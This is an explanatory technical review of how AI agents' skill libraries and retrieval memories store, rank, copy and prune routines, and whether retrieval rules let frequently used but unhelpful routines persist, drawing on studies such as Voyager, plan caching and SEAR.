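# Skill libraries and retrieval memory in AI agents: which stored routines persist, and whether selection favours self-perpetuating ones

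## How agents store routines, and why some outlast others

Skill libraries and retrieval memories store procedures from an AI agent's past work for reuse. An agent here is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that reads and writes text. The program gives the model a task, then repeatedly carries out the actions the model writes (such as a web search, a shell command or a button click) and returns the results to it until the task ends.

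What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and these usually stay fixed once the model is in service. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, notes that updating a model continuously is costly and risky. Many developers could not do it anyway, because they can only send text to the model and receive text back through a company's interface. So whatever an agent works out during a task is lost when its context window, the text the model can read at one time, closes. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), another survey of the field, gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of null-pointer error a hundred times and treats the next one as new.

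The usual remedy is a library of routines, which are stored items that an agent can reuse to act. The library can change from one task to the next while the model stays fixed. Some systems change both. In *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a small model and its library together. Developers want libraries because they save money and can make an agent more capable, though the second benefit depends heavily on which routines the library holds. On SkillsBench, a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues discuss, routines curated by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while routines the agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

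### Four kinds of routine

Storing routines as code began with Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. For each goal, the language model GPT-4 wrote a small program, such as craftStoneShovel(). The game ran the program and returned errors and messages, GPT-4 revised it for up to four rounds, and a second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the agent had met the goal. If it had, the system added the program to the library. An older model, GPT-3.5, wrote a description of the program, and the system turned the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. For each new goal, the system retrieved the five programs with the closest descriptions and gave them to GPT-4.

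The benefit of Voyager's skill library appeared late. Voyager took 11 rounds of prompting on average to reach stone tools, against 9 for a version without the library. But over three runs of up to 160 rounds each, only the version with the library made a diamond tool, and it did so once. The gap was clearer in a new world, where crafting a compass took 18 rounds with the stored programs and 26 without them.

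Cached plans are routines stored mainly to save money. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) adds a cache to agents in which an expensive model plans and a cheap one carries out the plan. Suppose a user asks for Costco's working capital ratio in 2019. A small model reduces the question to the keyword "working capital ratio" and looks it up in the cache. If there is no match, the expensive model writes a plan. Afterwards, the system removes the company name and figures from the log and stores the remaining template (get total current assets and total current liabilities, then divide) under the keyword. When someone later asks for Best Buy's ratio in 2021, the keyword matches exactly, and a cheap model fills in the template and arrives at 1.19. Across the paper's benchmarks, the method halved costs and kept about 97% of the accuracy of an agent that always planned with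 the expensive model.

A third kind is the written procedure. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes the best-known format, a folder whose main file is called SKILL.md. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025. One such folder, or skill, lets the agent Claude fill in PDF forms. At startup, Claude loads only the name and description of every installed skill. If it selects the PDF skill as relevant to the task, it reads SKILL.md, and if the task involves a form, it also reads a second file of form-filling instructions. The folder also holds a script that lists a form's fields, which Claude can run without reading the script itself.

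Recorded cases are the least processed kind of stored routine. Each is the complete log of a past run, which the model reads as an example to imitate. Jiang and colleagues would class such a log as episodic memory, a record of what happened rather than how to act, but the distinction is less clear once an agent copies what it did last time. Zhang and colleagues compared complete logs with their templates, storing the logs under the same sort of keyword. On a set of questions about company accounts, the logs gave 72% accuracy against 85.5% for the templates, and cost slightly more, because the cheap planning model had trouble with long unedited text. Strong models can have the same trouble. In *SkillFlow*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents through 166 workplace tasks, grouped into 20 families that each share a workflow. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 62.65% of the tasks with no memory,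 but only 51.04% with the full history of earlier tasks pasted in front of each new one.

All four kinds of routine have two parts. The first is the content the agent uses, such as code, a plan, instructions or a log. The second determines whether the agent uses that content at all, and may be an embedded description, a keyword, or two lines at the top of a file. Jiang and colleagues include both parts in their definition of a skill as a tuple (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π the policy that chooses actions, T the condition for stopping, and R the interface through which an agent calls it. The definition doesn't require C to be accurate about π, so a good procedure can have a poor description and a mediocre one can have a description that seems to fit almost anything.

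### One task through the loop

Li writes the library at time t as Lₜ and treats each change as a step from Lₜ to Lₜ₊₁. An event triggers the update, a signal (a reward, a critique, a failed test) guides it, and the system applies one or more operations such as adding, refining, merging or pruning. For example, suppose an agent has to copy the totals from a scanned supplier invoice into a spreadsheet. Its library holds one routine described as "read totals from supplier invoices" and another described as "extract data from business documents".

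The first step is retrieval, which picks routines from the library for the agent, and it is also the first point where one routine can gain on another. The system compares the task with each routine's description and takes the closest few. If a task fits both a narrow routine and a broad one, the narrow one probably ranks higher, but over a month of contracts, receipts and bank statements, the broad one will come up far more often. The quality of the procedure doesn't directly affect which routines are retrieved. For this reason, Anthropic advises skill writers to take particular care over the name and description.

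After retrieving several routines, the agent may follow one closely, borrow a line from another and ignore the rest. A system that counts retrievals will add one to the use count of each, including those that made no difference.

Then a test, a human, or the agent's own model scores the result. Any of these can be wrong: Voyager's critic sometimes failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. Even a correct score for the task is a poor measure of whether a routine helped. Zhu and colleagues describe two ways in which routines get the wrong credit. If three routines were in view when the task succeeded, systems commonly credit all three, even if one was useless. And a routine used on easy tasks collects successes that the agent would have had without it, while one that helps on hard tasks collects failures. In the invoice example, any routine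 the agent retrieves will look better when the scan is clean.

Write-back saves the outcome as a new routine or a change to an old one, and the admission step determines whether the new item is kept. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, the model writes a patch after every task, which can create, overwrite or delete files in the library. Voyager adds a program whenever the critic approves, and because GPT-4 had the retrieved programs in its prompt, the new program may call an old one or copy from it. Frequently retrieved routines therefore have more chances to pass their methods on to new ones. This doesn't happen in plan caching, because a successful lookup writes nothing back and only a failed lookup creates a template. It is less clear how strictly plan caching controls admission. Zhang and colleagues describe storing a template only after a run with correct outputs, but their published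 algorithm stores one after every failed lookup, without checking the answer.

Refinement rewrites, merges or summarises routines already in the library. Li works through a maintenance cycle modelled on a system named AutoRefine. After a failure or a periodic review, the system patches an ambiguous step in one procedure, combines two that duplicate each other, and sets aside a third that has performed badly. Each edited version must pass a check before it replaces the original. If it fails, the original can stay in place, which favours existing versions. Merging also affects what persists, because an agent that combines the two invoice routines keeps some of their wording and discards the rest.

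The last step is pruning, which removes routines according to a rule. Voyager had no such step and describes its library as "ever-growing". When a plan cache is full, it drops the template that has gone unused the longest, which is one of several deletion rules in use. Under that rule, each retrieval of a routine delays its deletion, whether or not the answer was right. The agent then searches the changed library on its next task.

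### Useful, used and lasting

Three properties of a routine are easy to run together, and most of the confusion about these libraries comes from doing so.

A routine is useful if the agent does better with it than without it. Zhu and colleagues make this exact:

usefulness = success rate when the system supplies the routine − success rate when the system withholds it

with the tasks and the model held the same. Usefulness in this sense depends on the model as much as on the routine. In one of their training runs, the system came to estimate that the model succeeded 97% of the time without a certain routine, and it retired the routine with a measured usefulness of zero. A different routine stayed to the end of training on a usefulness of 0.07, measured over 310 comparisons. Few agents keep any such record. What they usually store is a utility score, the system's own estimate of how useful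 a routine is, and that estimate can be far off.

A routine is used if the agent retrieves or runs it often. Frequent use does not necessarily mean that stored skills help. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT 5.3 Codex drew on its stored skills in 84.94% of tasks and scored 6.02 points lower than with no library, while Claude Opus 4.6 drew on its own in only 45.78% and scored 8.43 points higher. Across all eleven models tested, the correlation between the rate of use and the gain works out at about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from no relation in so small a sample. These figures are for whole libraries, and the models ran inside different agent programs, so the results cannot establish anything about a single routine.

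Zhang and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison inside one system. When they let keywords match loosely instead of exactly, the share of questions answered from the cache rose from 46% to 64%, and accuracy fell from 85.5% to 77%. The agent was relying on its templates more and getting less from them. (It was also a good deal cheaper to run, so a developer might still take the trade.)

A routine lasts if it stays in the library and in use. In Voyager, every program stays in the library, whether good or bad. Mistakes can also stay in use. Zhao and colleagues found that once a model had written an incorrect skill into its library, the error often carried over to later tasks. Nearly all the models could write skills, and the researchers trace most of the difference between strong and weak models to whether the model can repair a bad one.

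Sometimes useful routines surely do get used, and used routines last, but each link depends on a rule that somebody chose, and the rule is based on a description, a count or a grade rather than on usefulness itself. Differential persistence means that some routines stay longer than others because of features they have. Whether it amounts to natural selection depends on conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. The practical question, which can be asked without those conditions, is how much of the difference in persistence comes from usefulness and how much from something else. The extreme case is a self-perpetuating routine, one with a feature that raises its own persistence by some path other than helping with tasks. Nobody has to intend this, and a vague description might be enough to cause it.

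### A toy library

A small invented example illustrates these distinctions with numbers. A library holds four routines, A, B, C and D, with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. A and B have narrow descriptions that each match one kind of task, while C and D have broad ones that each match three. In the simplest version, no descriptions overlap, so there are eight kinds of task, all equally frequent. For the last column, we also assume that the agent would succeed 55% of the time on every kind of task if it had no routine.

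| Routine | True success rate | Kinds of task matched | Uses in 800 tasks | Successes | Successes gained or lost against no routine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 100 | 90 | +35 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 100 | 80 | +25 |
| C | 0.6 | 3 | 300 | 180 | +15 |
| D | 0.5 | 3 | 300 | 150 | −15 |

D does harm, because the agent would have had 15 more successes over 800 tasks without it. Yet D has been used three times as often as A and has more recorded successes than A or B. If the library had room for only two routines, ranking them by success rate would keep A and B. Ranking them by use count would keep C and D, and so would ranking them by total successes, even though that sounds like a measure of merit.

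A broad routine can still be useful. C has the same reach as D, and it helps a little because the agent succeeds more often with it than without it on the tasks for which it is retrieved. If the agent's unaided success rate on those tasks were 65%, C would also do harm, even though every count in its record would be the same.

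## How retrieval makes used routines more likely to be used again

In the toy library, D was used often because its description was broad, and its earlier uses did not make later ones more likely. Many real systems also consider past use when they rank routines or decide how long to keep them, so each use raises the chance of another.

### From similarity to past use

The simplest way to choose routines is similarity search, the method Voyager used. The system compares the embedding of the current task, q, with the embedding of each routine, d:

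sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

This number, the cosine similarity, is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Some systems set a minimum similarity as well as taking only the closest few routines. Gupta and Hsu (2026), in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices*, describe a talking toy for children that ignores any memory below a fixed similarity, to keep irrelevant memories out of its replies. When a system ranks routines by similarity alone, past retrievals don't change a routine's score for a given task.

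The best-known formula that adds past use comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation of a small town in which a language model controlled the characters. Each character had a log of observations, and the system ranked them by

score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives once, when it stores the memory. Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the system last retrieved the memory (not since the event itself). Recency halves in about 138 game hours, just under six days, and one retrieval resets it to 1.

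The system then rescales each term so that the highest value in the log becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. The most recently retrieved memory therefore scores a full point more for recency than the least recently retrieved one, even if the two were last retrieved only a few hours apart. This one-point advantage equals the difference in relevance score between the most and least relevant memories. The memory gets it whether or not its last retrieval was useful. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

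In other systems, past use affects how long a memory lasts rather than how high it ranks. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, gave a chatbot companion a forgetting curve modelled on the work of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

R = exp(−t / S)

R is retention, t is the time since the last recall, and S is the memory's strength. S starts at 1, and each recall adds 1 to it and resets t to zero. Gupta and Hsu use the same rule, measure t in days, and delete a memory when R falls below a threshold. A memory therefore lasts S × ln(1/threshold) days after its latest use. If the threshold were 0.1, a memory never recalled would last 2.3 days, and one recalled nine times would last 23. Each recall adds the same 2.3 days regardless of the outcome, and a memory that lasts longer has more chances to be recalled again. Gupta and Hsu didn't simulate the passage of time in their tests,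 so the results can't show how the rule shapes a library over months.

A more elaborate version of strength appears in Bhardwaj (2026), *SuperLocalMemory V3.3*, a memory for coding agents. Leaving aside a minimum value, the formula is

S = α log(1 + a) + β × importance + γ × confirmations + δ × emotional salience

where a is the number of times the system has accessed the memory. Because of the logarithm, the first few accesses matter much more than later ones. Bhardwaj simulated 170 stored facts over 30 days. Facts accessed daily ended with an average strength of 11.28, against 1.69 for facts accessed once, and the system deleted the second group. Bhardwaj presents this 6.7-fold difference as a sign that the rule discriminates well, and describes the access count as the dominant factor. But the daily group also started with higher importance and more confirmations. With the published weight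 of α = 2, the access counts explain about 5.5 of the 9.6 points between the groups. More importantly, the simulation fixed in advance which facts were accessed daily, so it shows that the formula can tell frequently accessed facts from rarely accessed ones, and nothing about whether the frequently accessed ones were better.

Success does count in SkeMex, a skill library for medical agents that Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Experience Makes Skillful*. It ranks skills by

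score = λ₁ × similarity + λ₂ × utility + λ₃ × strength

The system updates a skill's utility by comparing each run's reward with a running average for the same clinical category, such as treatment planning. If the agent followed a skill, the skill helped, and the run scored 1 against an average of 0.4, the skill gets credit in proportion to 0.6. If the average is 0.9, the credit is in proportion to 0.1. A skill that the agent retrieved but ignored gets none. These rules partly correct the undue credit that, as Zhu and colleagues noted, routines get on easy tasks. The strength term still decays with time, so a skill that falls out of use drops in the ranking even if its utility hasn't changed.

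*HYPERSKILL* (Xu, Yang and Huang, 2026) finds past runs that resemble the current task, counts how many of them contain each skill, and ranks the skills by that count. It uses similarity to the task only to break ties. Failed runs count as much as successful ones. However, a failed run mostly contributes warnings about what to avoid, and a warning based on many failures may be a good one. The system stores a utility score for each skill, based on success rate and number of steps, but uses it only for pruning and merging.

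In this system, retrieval can raise a skill's count only indirectly. After each task, a model extracts skills from the run. If one closely resembles an existing skill, the system merges the two and links the new run to the existing skill. An agent that follows a retrieved skill will probably produce a run from which the model extracts the same skill again.

| Rule | Does retrieval alone help a routine? | Does success help it? |
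| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity search | No | No |
| *Generative Agents* | Yes, recency returns to its maximum | No |
| Zhong and colleagues | Yes, it lasts longer | No |
| Bhardwaj | Yes, by the logarithm of the access count | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Not through the utility term | Yes, if the result beats the category average |
| Xu and colleagues | Only if the model extracts it again from the new run | Not in the ranking |

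### Two routines in an urn

The Pólya urn is a standard mathematical model of this kind of feedback. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) reviews its many variants and their applications in biology and economics. Suppose that A and B from the toy library, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, now compete for the same tasks. The urn starts with one ball for each routine. For every task, the system draws a ball at random, uses that routine, and puts the ball back along with another of the same kind. The chance of choosing a routine is therefore proportional to one plus the number of times it has been drawn.

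After two tasks, the chance that A has had both uses is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that B has had both is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one use each. After any number of tasks, every possible split of uses is equally likely. A's long-run share can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and there is a 20% chance that one of the two ends up with more than 90% of the uses. These odds don't depend on the success rates, so they would be the same if B worked only 10% of the time. *A Central Limit Theorem and its Applications to Multicolor Randomly Reinforced Urns* (2009) covers a wider class of urns, in which the number of balls added can vary. The final share is also random in these urns when both colours gain equally.

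A head start matters a great deal in this model. Suppose B's count has reached ten when the agent writes A, which enters with a count of one. A's expected share stays at 1/11, and the chance that it eventually ends up with most of the uses is about one in a thousand, even though it is the better routine.

Now suppose that the system adds a ball only when the task succeeds. The better routine then wins. By a theorem that *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) sets out, A's share of the urn tends to 1. But it gets there very slowly. *A Gaussian Process Approximation for a two-color Randomly Reinforced Urns* (2011) gives the rate, building on a result that Durham and Yu published in 1990. After t tasks, the number of times the system has used the weaker routine grows as t raised to the ratio of the two success rates:

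uses of B ∝ t^(0.8/0.9) ≈ t^0.89

so B's uses relative to A's shrink only as about t^(−0.11). To halve that ratio, the library needs 512 times as many tasks. A library with 1,000 tasks behind it would have to reach 512,000.

Selection is much faster when the gap in quality is bigger. If the competing routine succeeds half the time, A needs only about five times as many tasks to halve the ratio. Counting successes can therefore displace a poor routine in a reasonable time, but it will hardly separate a good routine from a slightly better one within the life of most libraries. It also relies on the system recognising success correctly, since inflated scores would also make a routine more likely to be retrieved.

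So far the chance of choosing a routine has been proportional to its count, but it can instead be proportional to the count raised to a power p. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* describes the two main cases. When p is above 1, one routine gets all but a finite number of the uses, and when p is below 1, the shares even out. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* adds that, for p between 1/2 and 1, one routine still eventually takes a permanent lead, although the lead becomes small as a share of the total.

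With p = 2, there is a 54% chance that the system only ever uses the routine it happens to choose first. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) proves a general condition for a broad class of models. If F(j) is the weight that a routine has at count j, one routine is certain to take over when the sum of 1/F(j) over all counts is finite, and otherwise this never happens. The sum is finite for F(j) = j² but infinite for F(j) = j, so choice in proportion to use is a borderline case in which no routine takes over.

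Real retrievers take the top few routines rather than drawing at random, so when two routines match the task equally well, the one with the higher use term always ranks first. This gives it a larger advantage than it would have in random draws weighted by any power of the use count. Taking the logarithm of the count doesn't remove the advantage, because the larger count still has the larger logarithm. Variety in the tasks does reduce it. If one invoice is closer to routine A's description and the next is closer to routine B's, both get used, and the use term decides only the near-ties. The number of near-ties depends on the weights. In the *Generative Agents* formula, the use term can outweigh almost any difference in relevance.

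Heavily skewed use is therefore weak evidence of quality. In an urn with a very large number of routines and one starting ball for each, chance alone gives the most-used tenth about a third of all uses. In SEAR, which the next section discusses, a tenth of the skills account for 40 to 68% of uses. That is more than a third, but a slightly steeper choice rule could produce it even if all the skills were equally good.

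### The case for counting use

Research on human memory offers a good argument for ranking by past use. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, started from the idea that a memory system can't make everything available at once, so it should favour whatever the person is most likely to need next. They then asked whether past use predicts need. Because they could not record every demand on people's memories, they used two years of *New York Times* headlines, recorded speech to children, and nearly five years of Anderson's incoming e-mail as substitutes. Headlines can stand in for these demands because a word in a headline makes a reader recall what it refers to.

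For each source, the study measured how an item's frequency over 100 days (or 100 utterances, for the speech) related to its probability of appearing on the next one. The relationship was close to linear. In the headlines, a word's probability of appearing on day 101 equalled the fraction of the past 100 days on which it had appeared. For e-mail senders the probability was 0.9 times that fraction, and for words spoken to children it was 0.76 times. The odds of an item appearing also fell as a power of the time since its last appearance, with exponents between 0.73 and 0.83.

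An agent that has needed its invoice routine on 40 of the last 100 days will probably need it again soon. A record of past use therefore gives the retriever useful information that the wording of the task may not provide. Xu and colleagues make a similar argument for their co-occurrence count, and report gains of up to 11.51 percentage points on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. Those gains are for the whole system, of which the ranking rule is only one part.

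Anderson and Schooler found that exponential decay did not fit any of their three data sources, yet both *Generative Agents* and MemoryBank use it. Under a power law with exponent 0.73, an item last seen 100 days ago has about 1/29 of the odds of appearing again that an item seen yesterday has. Under MemoryBank's formula, the retention of a memory of strength 10 after 100 days is about 1/20,000 of its retention after one day. An exponential rule would probably discard a routine for quarterly accounts long before the next quarter.

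The spacing of past uses also matters. Among headline words that appeared exactly twice in the window, the chance of reappearing fell faster if the two appearances were close together (an exponent of 0.49, against 0.20 when they were far apart). MemoryBank adds 1 to a memory's strength for every recall, regardless of spacing. If a skill library used this rule, an agent that retried a failed task ten times with the same routine would add 10 to that routine's strength.

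### When the retriever makes its own evidence

Anderson and Schooler's argument depends on where the counts come from. The *New York Times* printed "Reagan" on 52 of 100 days, and what its readers remembered had no effect on that number. In an agent library, the count records what the retriever selected. If the retriever ranks the broad routine first on Monday, that routine has one more use on Tuesday, even if a different routine would have been better. The count therefore reflects both what the tasks needed and how the retriever ranked routines earlier. Need in these data is also different from usefulness, since an agent may need some invoice routine every day and still have a bad one.

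An older system showed how far this can go. ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a program that psychologists use to model human thinking. It gives each item in memory an activation, and the item with the highest activation is the easiest to retrieve. The formula follows from Anderson and Schooler's analysis:

B = log Σ tⱼ^(−d)

Here tⱼ is the time since the jth use, the sum runs over all past uses, and d is a decay rate, normally 0.5. Each retrieval counts as a use, so one item can become so active that the model retrieves it repeatedly and never reaches the others. Young pointed this out in 2003, and Lebiere and Best (2009) describe it in *Balancing Long-Term Reinforcement and Short-Term Inhibition*. Modellers had been avoiding these loops by hand, for example by tagging items the model had just retrieved.

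Lebiere and Best proposed to subtract a second term that depends only on the latest use:

B = log Σ tⱼ^(−d) − log(1 + (tₙ / tₛ)^(−dₛ))

where tₙ is the time since the latest use, tₛ sets how long the inhibition lasts, and dₛ sets how fast it fades. With tₛ = 10 and dₛ = 1, an item that the model has used once is about as hard to retrieve one step later as it is 100 steps later, and is easiest to retrieve after about ten. They chose this shape because it matches written text. In *Ulysses* and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a word rarely follows itself immediately, and is most likely to come up again some eight to ten words later.

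The new formula was tested on a model with ten items that all had the same history. The model was asked to retrieve any item, up to 1,000 times. With the old formula, it would have immediately started retrieving the same item over and over. With the new one, it moved among the items but retrieved some more often than others. This inequality grew as the run continued, and the retrieval frequencies followed a power law. Since the ten items started out identical, the inequality didn't reflect any difference in merit. The inhibition term prevents the loop, but it gives the model no information about which items are better.

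This remedy may not suit agent libraries. An agent with fifty invoices to enter needs the same routine fifty times in a row, and short-term inhibition would hide it after the first use. The ACT-R test was also an extreme case, because any item was an acceptable answer. A real task gives the retriever something to match, so runaway retrieval seems most likely where a library holds several routines that fit the same tasks about equally well. Libraries that store a new routine after every success and seldom merge similar ones may well contain many groups like this.

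### Libraries in which almost nothing is reused

These feedback effects all need repeated use, and some libraries have hardly any. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two mathematics systems whose developers had reported that building a library improved accuracy. The first, LEGO-Prover, writes formal proofs for the proof checker Isabelle and stores lemmas, small proved results that later proofs could use. It had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 appeared in the model's prompt in the released logs, which cover the final attempts on the problems it solved. One of those appeared word for word in two solutions, and none in three. A search by name, which allows for small edits, found six lemmas reused once and none reused twice.

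The second system, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer word problems and saves helper functions. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on 3,201 test questions, the final libraries contained 15 learned functions, not counting import statements. Only two were reused in a correct solution: a test for perfect squares, once, and a test for prime numbers, twice.

The researchers also tested the systems without reuse. In a small test on 12 problems, a version of LEGO-Prover that could not share anything between problems solved only one fewer than the original. For TroVE, they replaced the attempts that drew on the library with attempts that did not, keeping the total at 15 per question. Accuracy rose on three of the four subjects they tested, significantly on two. They attribute the original gains mostly to the systems correcting their own errors and taking a majority vote over many attempts.

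These experiments used models that are now old. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. The models could use a lemma when they had one. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a retrieved lemma word for word. But no lemma appeared word for word in a second proof with any of the three models. The researchers also checked whether the models adapted parts of lemmas, and found that retrieved lemmas were no more likely to resemble two different solutions than lemmas the model had never seen. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used roughly 6 to 14 times as much computing as an attempt by a simpler method with no library, and the simpler method did as well or better when given the same amount of computing.

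This seriously limits selection among routines. A count can't distinguish between two lemmas that have each been used once. Even with perfect records, it takes about 200 uses of each routine to distinguish a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.8 by the usual statistical standards. In those logs, about 94% of the lemmas in LEGO-Prover's library never reached a prompt. But retrieval sorted the lemmas only once, and no advantage built up from one use to the next. Counting retrievals would also have shown more than a thousand lemmas in use, although almost none helped with a second problem.

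Mathematics may be poorly suited to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's test questions are too varied to share much beyond what standard Python libraries already provide. Reuse can be common where tasks repeat, as in the plan cache of Zhang and colleagues. Evidence for strong selection in a library therefore needs to include how many times its routines were reused, and on how many different tasks.

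## How reused routines are copied and altered

A use count tracks a routine as a single item, but write-back can create copies of it. Suppose the invoice agent retrieves the log of an earlier invoice, follows the same steps with a new file name, and saves the finished run as a new case. The library now holds two nearly identical cases, and the next invoice can match either. If the first case took the total before tax by mistake, the second probably does too, and deleting the first would not remove the error from the second.

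### Saving a result can copy a routine

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this process in three agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next three seconds, and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. Each agent started with 100 to 180 stored cases, each containing a task and the agent's response, and retrieved one to four of them for every new task.

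The researchers compared four admission rules. One added nothing to the starting cases, and another added every result. A coarse filter used a language model's evaluation of the result (for EHRAgent, only whether the model classified the task as finished). A strict filter compared the result with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a human reviewer.

| Admission rule | EHRAgent, accuracy | AgentDriver, success rate | CIC-IoT Agent, accuracy | EHRAgent's final library |
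| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% | 100 cases |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% | 2,411 cases |
| Coarse filter | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% | 1,881 cases |
| Strict filter | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% | 1,012 cases |

Adding every new case gave worse results than adding none for all three agents, although the difference was negligible for the CIC-IoT Agent. With the coarse filter, EHRAgent was nearly twice as accurate as with the fixed memory, even though more than half of the cases it saved must have been wrong. The filter admitted 1,781 new cases, but the agent answered only about 750 of its 2,392 questions correctly. Accuracy likely improved anyway because code with a wrong final answer can still contain much that is correct, such as the names of the tables to search.

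Xiong and colleagues tested whether the agents were copying by measuring how closely each new task resembled the retrieved one, and how closely the two outputs resembled each other. For EHRAgent, they compared the questions by cosine similarity and the outputs with a program that detects plagiarism in code. Output similarity rose with task similarity, a tendency they call experience-following. They found a similar relationship for the other agents, and for AgentDriver with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

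These curves are weaker evidence of copying than they seem. They plot running averages over the whole run, and two running averages that drift upwards will correlate whatever the cause. Similar questions also tend to have similar right answers, so an agent that ignored its memory would produce some of the same pattern. For AgentDriver, the paper defines output similarity as closeness to the correct path, which would measure accuracy rather than copying.

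In a second experiment, the researchers ran another version of AgentDriver for each admission rule. It retrieved the same cases, but with the correct path in place of the one the agent had stored, so any difference in performance came from errors in the stored paths. The original agent immediately did worse than this version under every rule. The gap widened over time when the agent added everything or used the coarse filter. With the strict filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the original agent was ahead.

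Xiong and colleagues attribute the widening gap to error propagation, in which one saved mistake causes another, which the agent also saves. The experiment shows that stored errors harm later tasks. But the starting cases were all correct, and a growing share of what the agent retrieved was its own work. This would have widened the gap even if no error was ever copied twice.

A simple model shows how much depends on the filter. Suppose the agent copies the retrieved case half the time and is then right only if the case was right. The rest of the time it works out its own answer, and is right half the time. If q is the share of correct cases in the library, then

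success rate = 0.5 × q + 0.5 × 0.5

When every case in the library is correct, the agent succeeds 75% of the time. If the system saves every result, a quarter of the first new cases are wrong. The share of correct cases in the library then falls, and the success rate falls with it until both reach 50%, the agent's rate with no library. A filter that stops every error keeps the success rate at 75%, while one that lets through half of the errors lets it fall to about 64%.

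In this model, copied errors can cancel the benefit of a library but can't make the agent perform worse than it would without one. For that to happen, something else would have to go wrong, such as new mistakes in each copy or a retriever that picks wrong cases more often than right ones. All four admission rules used some kind of memory, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of the agents did worse than they would have with no memory.

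### Inheritance in a robot's library

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that write programs to control robot arms, provides much stronger evidence of copying across many tasks. In its main setting, an agent has one or two hours to write and debug a program for a task such as putting a banana in a bowl. The program then runs without the model. After each task, the system saves code skills and written notes from the best program, and the agent starts the next task with everything saved so far. The researchers call such a sequence a lineage. They tested seven models on 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones, using more than four years of agent running time.

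To avoid mistaking extra attempts for learning, the researchers also ran the same models on each simulated task with an empty library and the same time limit. In most settings, they ran everything three times. A separate judge scored the finished programs on ten starting positions the agent had never seen. On average, the library added 12 percentage points where a model succeeded on 30 to 80% of attempts without it, 3 points where the model succeeded less often, and under 1 point where it succeeded more often.

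Use within these libraries was uneven. On the hardest set of tasks, RoboLab, each lineage of Claude Opus 5 held more than 300 skills, and a typical finished program imported five of them. All the finished programs together imported only 16 to 21% of a lineage's skills. Over the first half of RoboLab, the three Opus lineages imported 202 different skills 660 times, an average of about three times each. By contrast, one skill for pinching the rim of a bowl appeared in 66 later programs. DeepSeek-v4-flash never reused 51 to 71% of the skills it wrote.

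Chance alone could produce much of this skew towards a few skills, but the heavily used skills also seem to have been mostly good ones. Wang and colleagues calculated each skill's lift, which is how much more often programs that import it succeed than programs that don't. Of the 42 Opus skills with at least three uses, 38 had positive lift, as did 23 of 24 for Kimi-k3. Lift has the weakness that Zhu and colleagues described, since a skill that the agent imports mainly on easy tasks will look helpful whether or not it is. The pattern also did not hold for every model, as GPT-5.6-sol's most-used skill had negative lift.

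Import counts also miss a lot of inheritance, because an agent can read a note and write its own version. Between 83 and 93% of the Opus programs contained identifiers (the names that programmers give to variables and functions) that appeared in inherited notes but not in the programs Opus wrote for the same tasks without a library. A shared arbitrary name that the model doesn't otherwise use is much better evidence of descent than a shared idea, because separate lineages often arrived at the same ideas under different names.

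The identifiers can't show whether the inherited material helped, and the amount of copying is a poor guide to the benefit. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, the library raised success on one set of tasks by 18 points, but the programs that copied most from the notes scored 75%, against 87% for those that copied nothing, perhaps because the model copied more on difficult tasks.

Later sessions also inherited mistaken beliefs. In one experiment, the agent had no judge and had to write its own test of success. One Opus run based its test on 16 attempts, in which the three failures all happened to leave the object unmoved. The test reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. Because a reported success ended the attempt, the robot stopped without trying another grasp 637 times. The agent had recorded the test's result in its notes as a fact, and every later session inherited it.

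That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Identical runs in this study sometimes differed by 20 points for no known reason, so the scores alone are weak evidence. The 637 abandoned attempts are better evidence because they show how the belief hurt performance.

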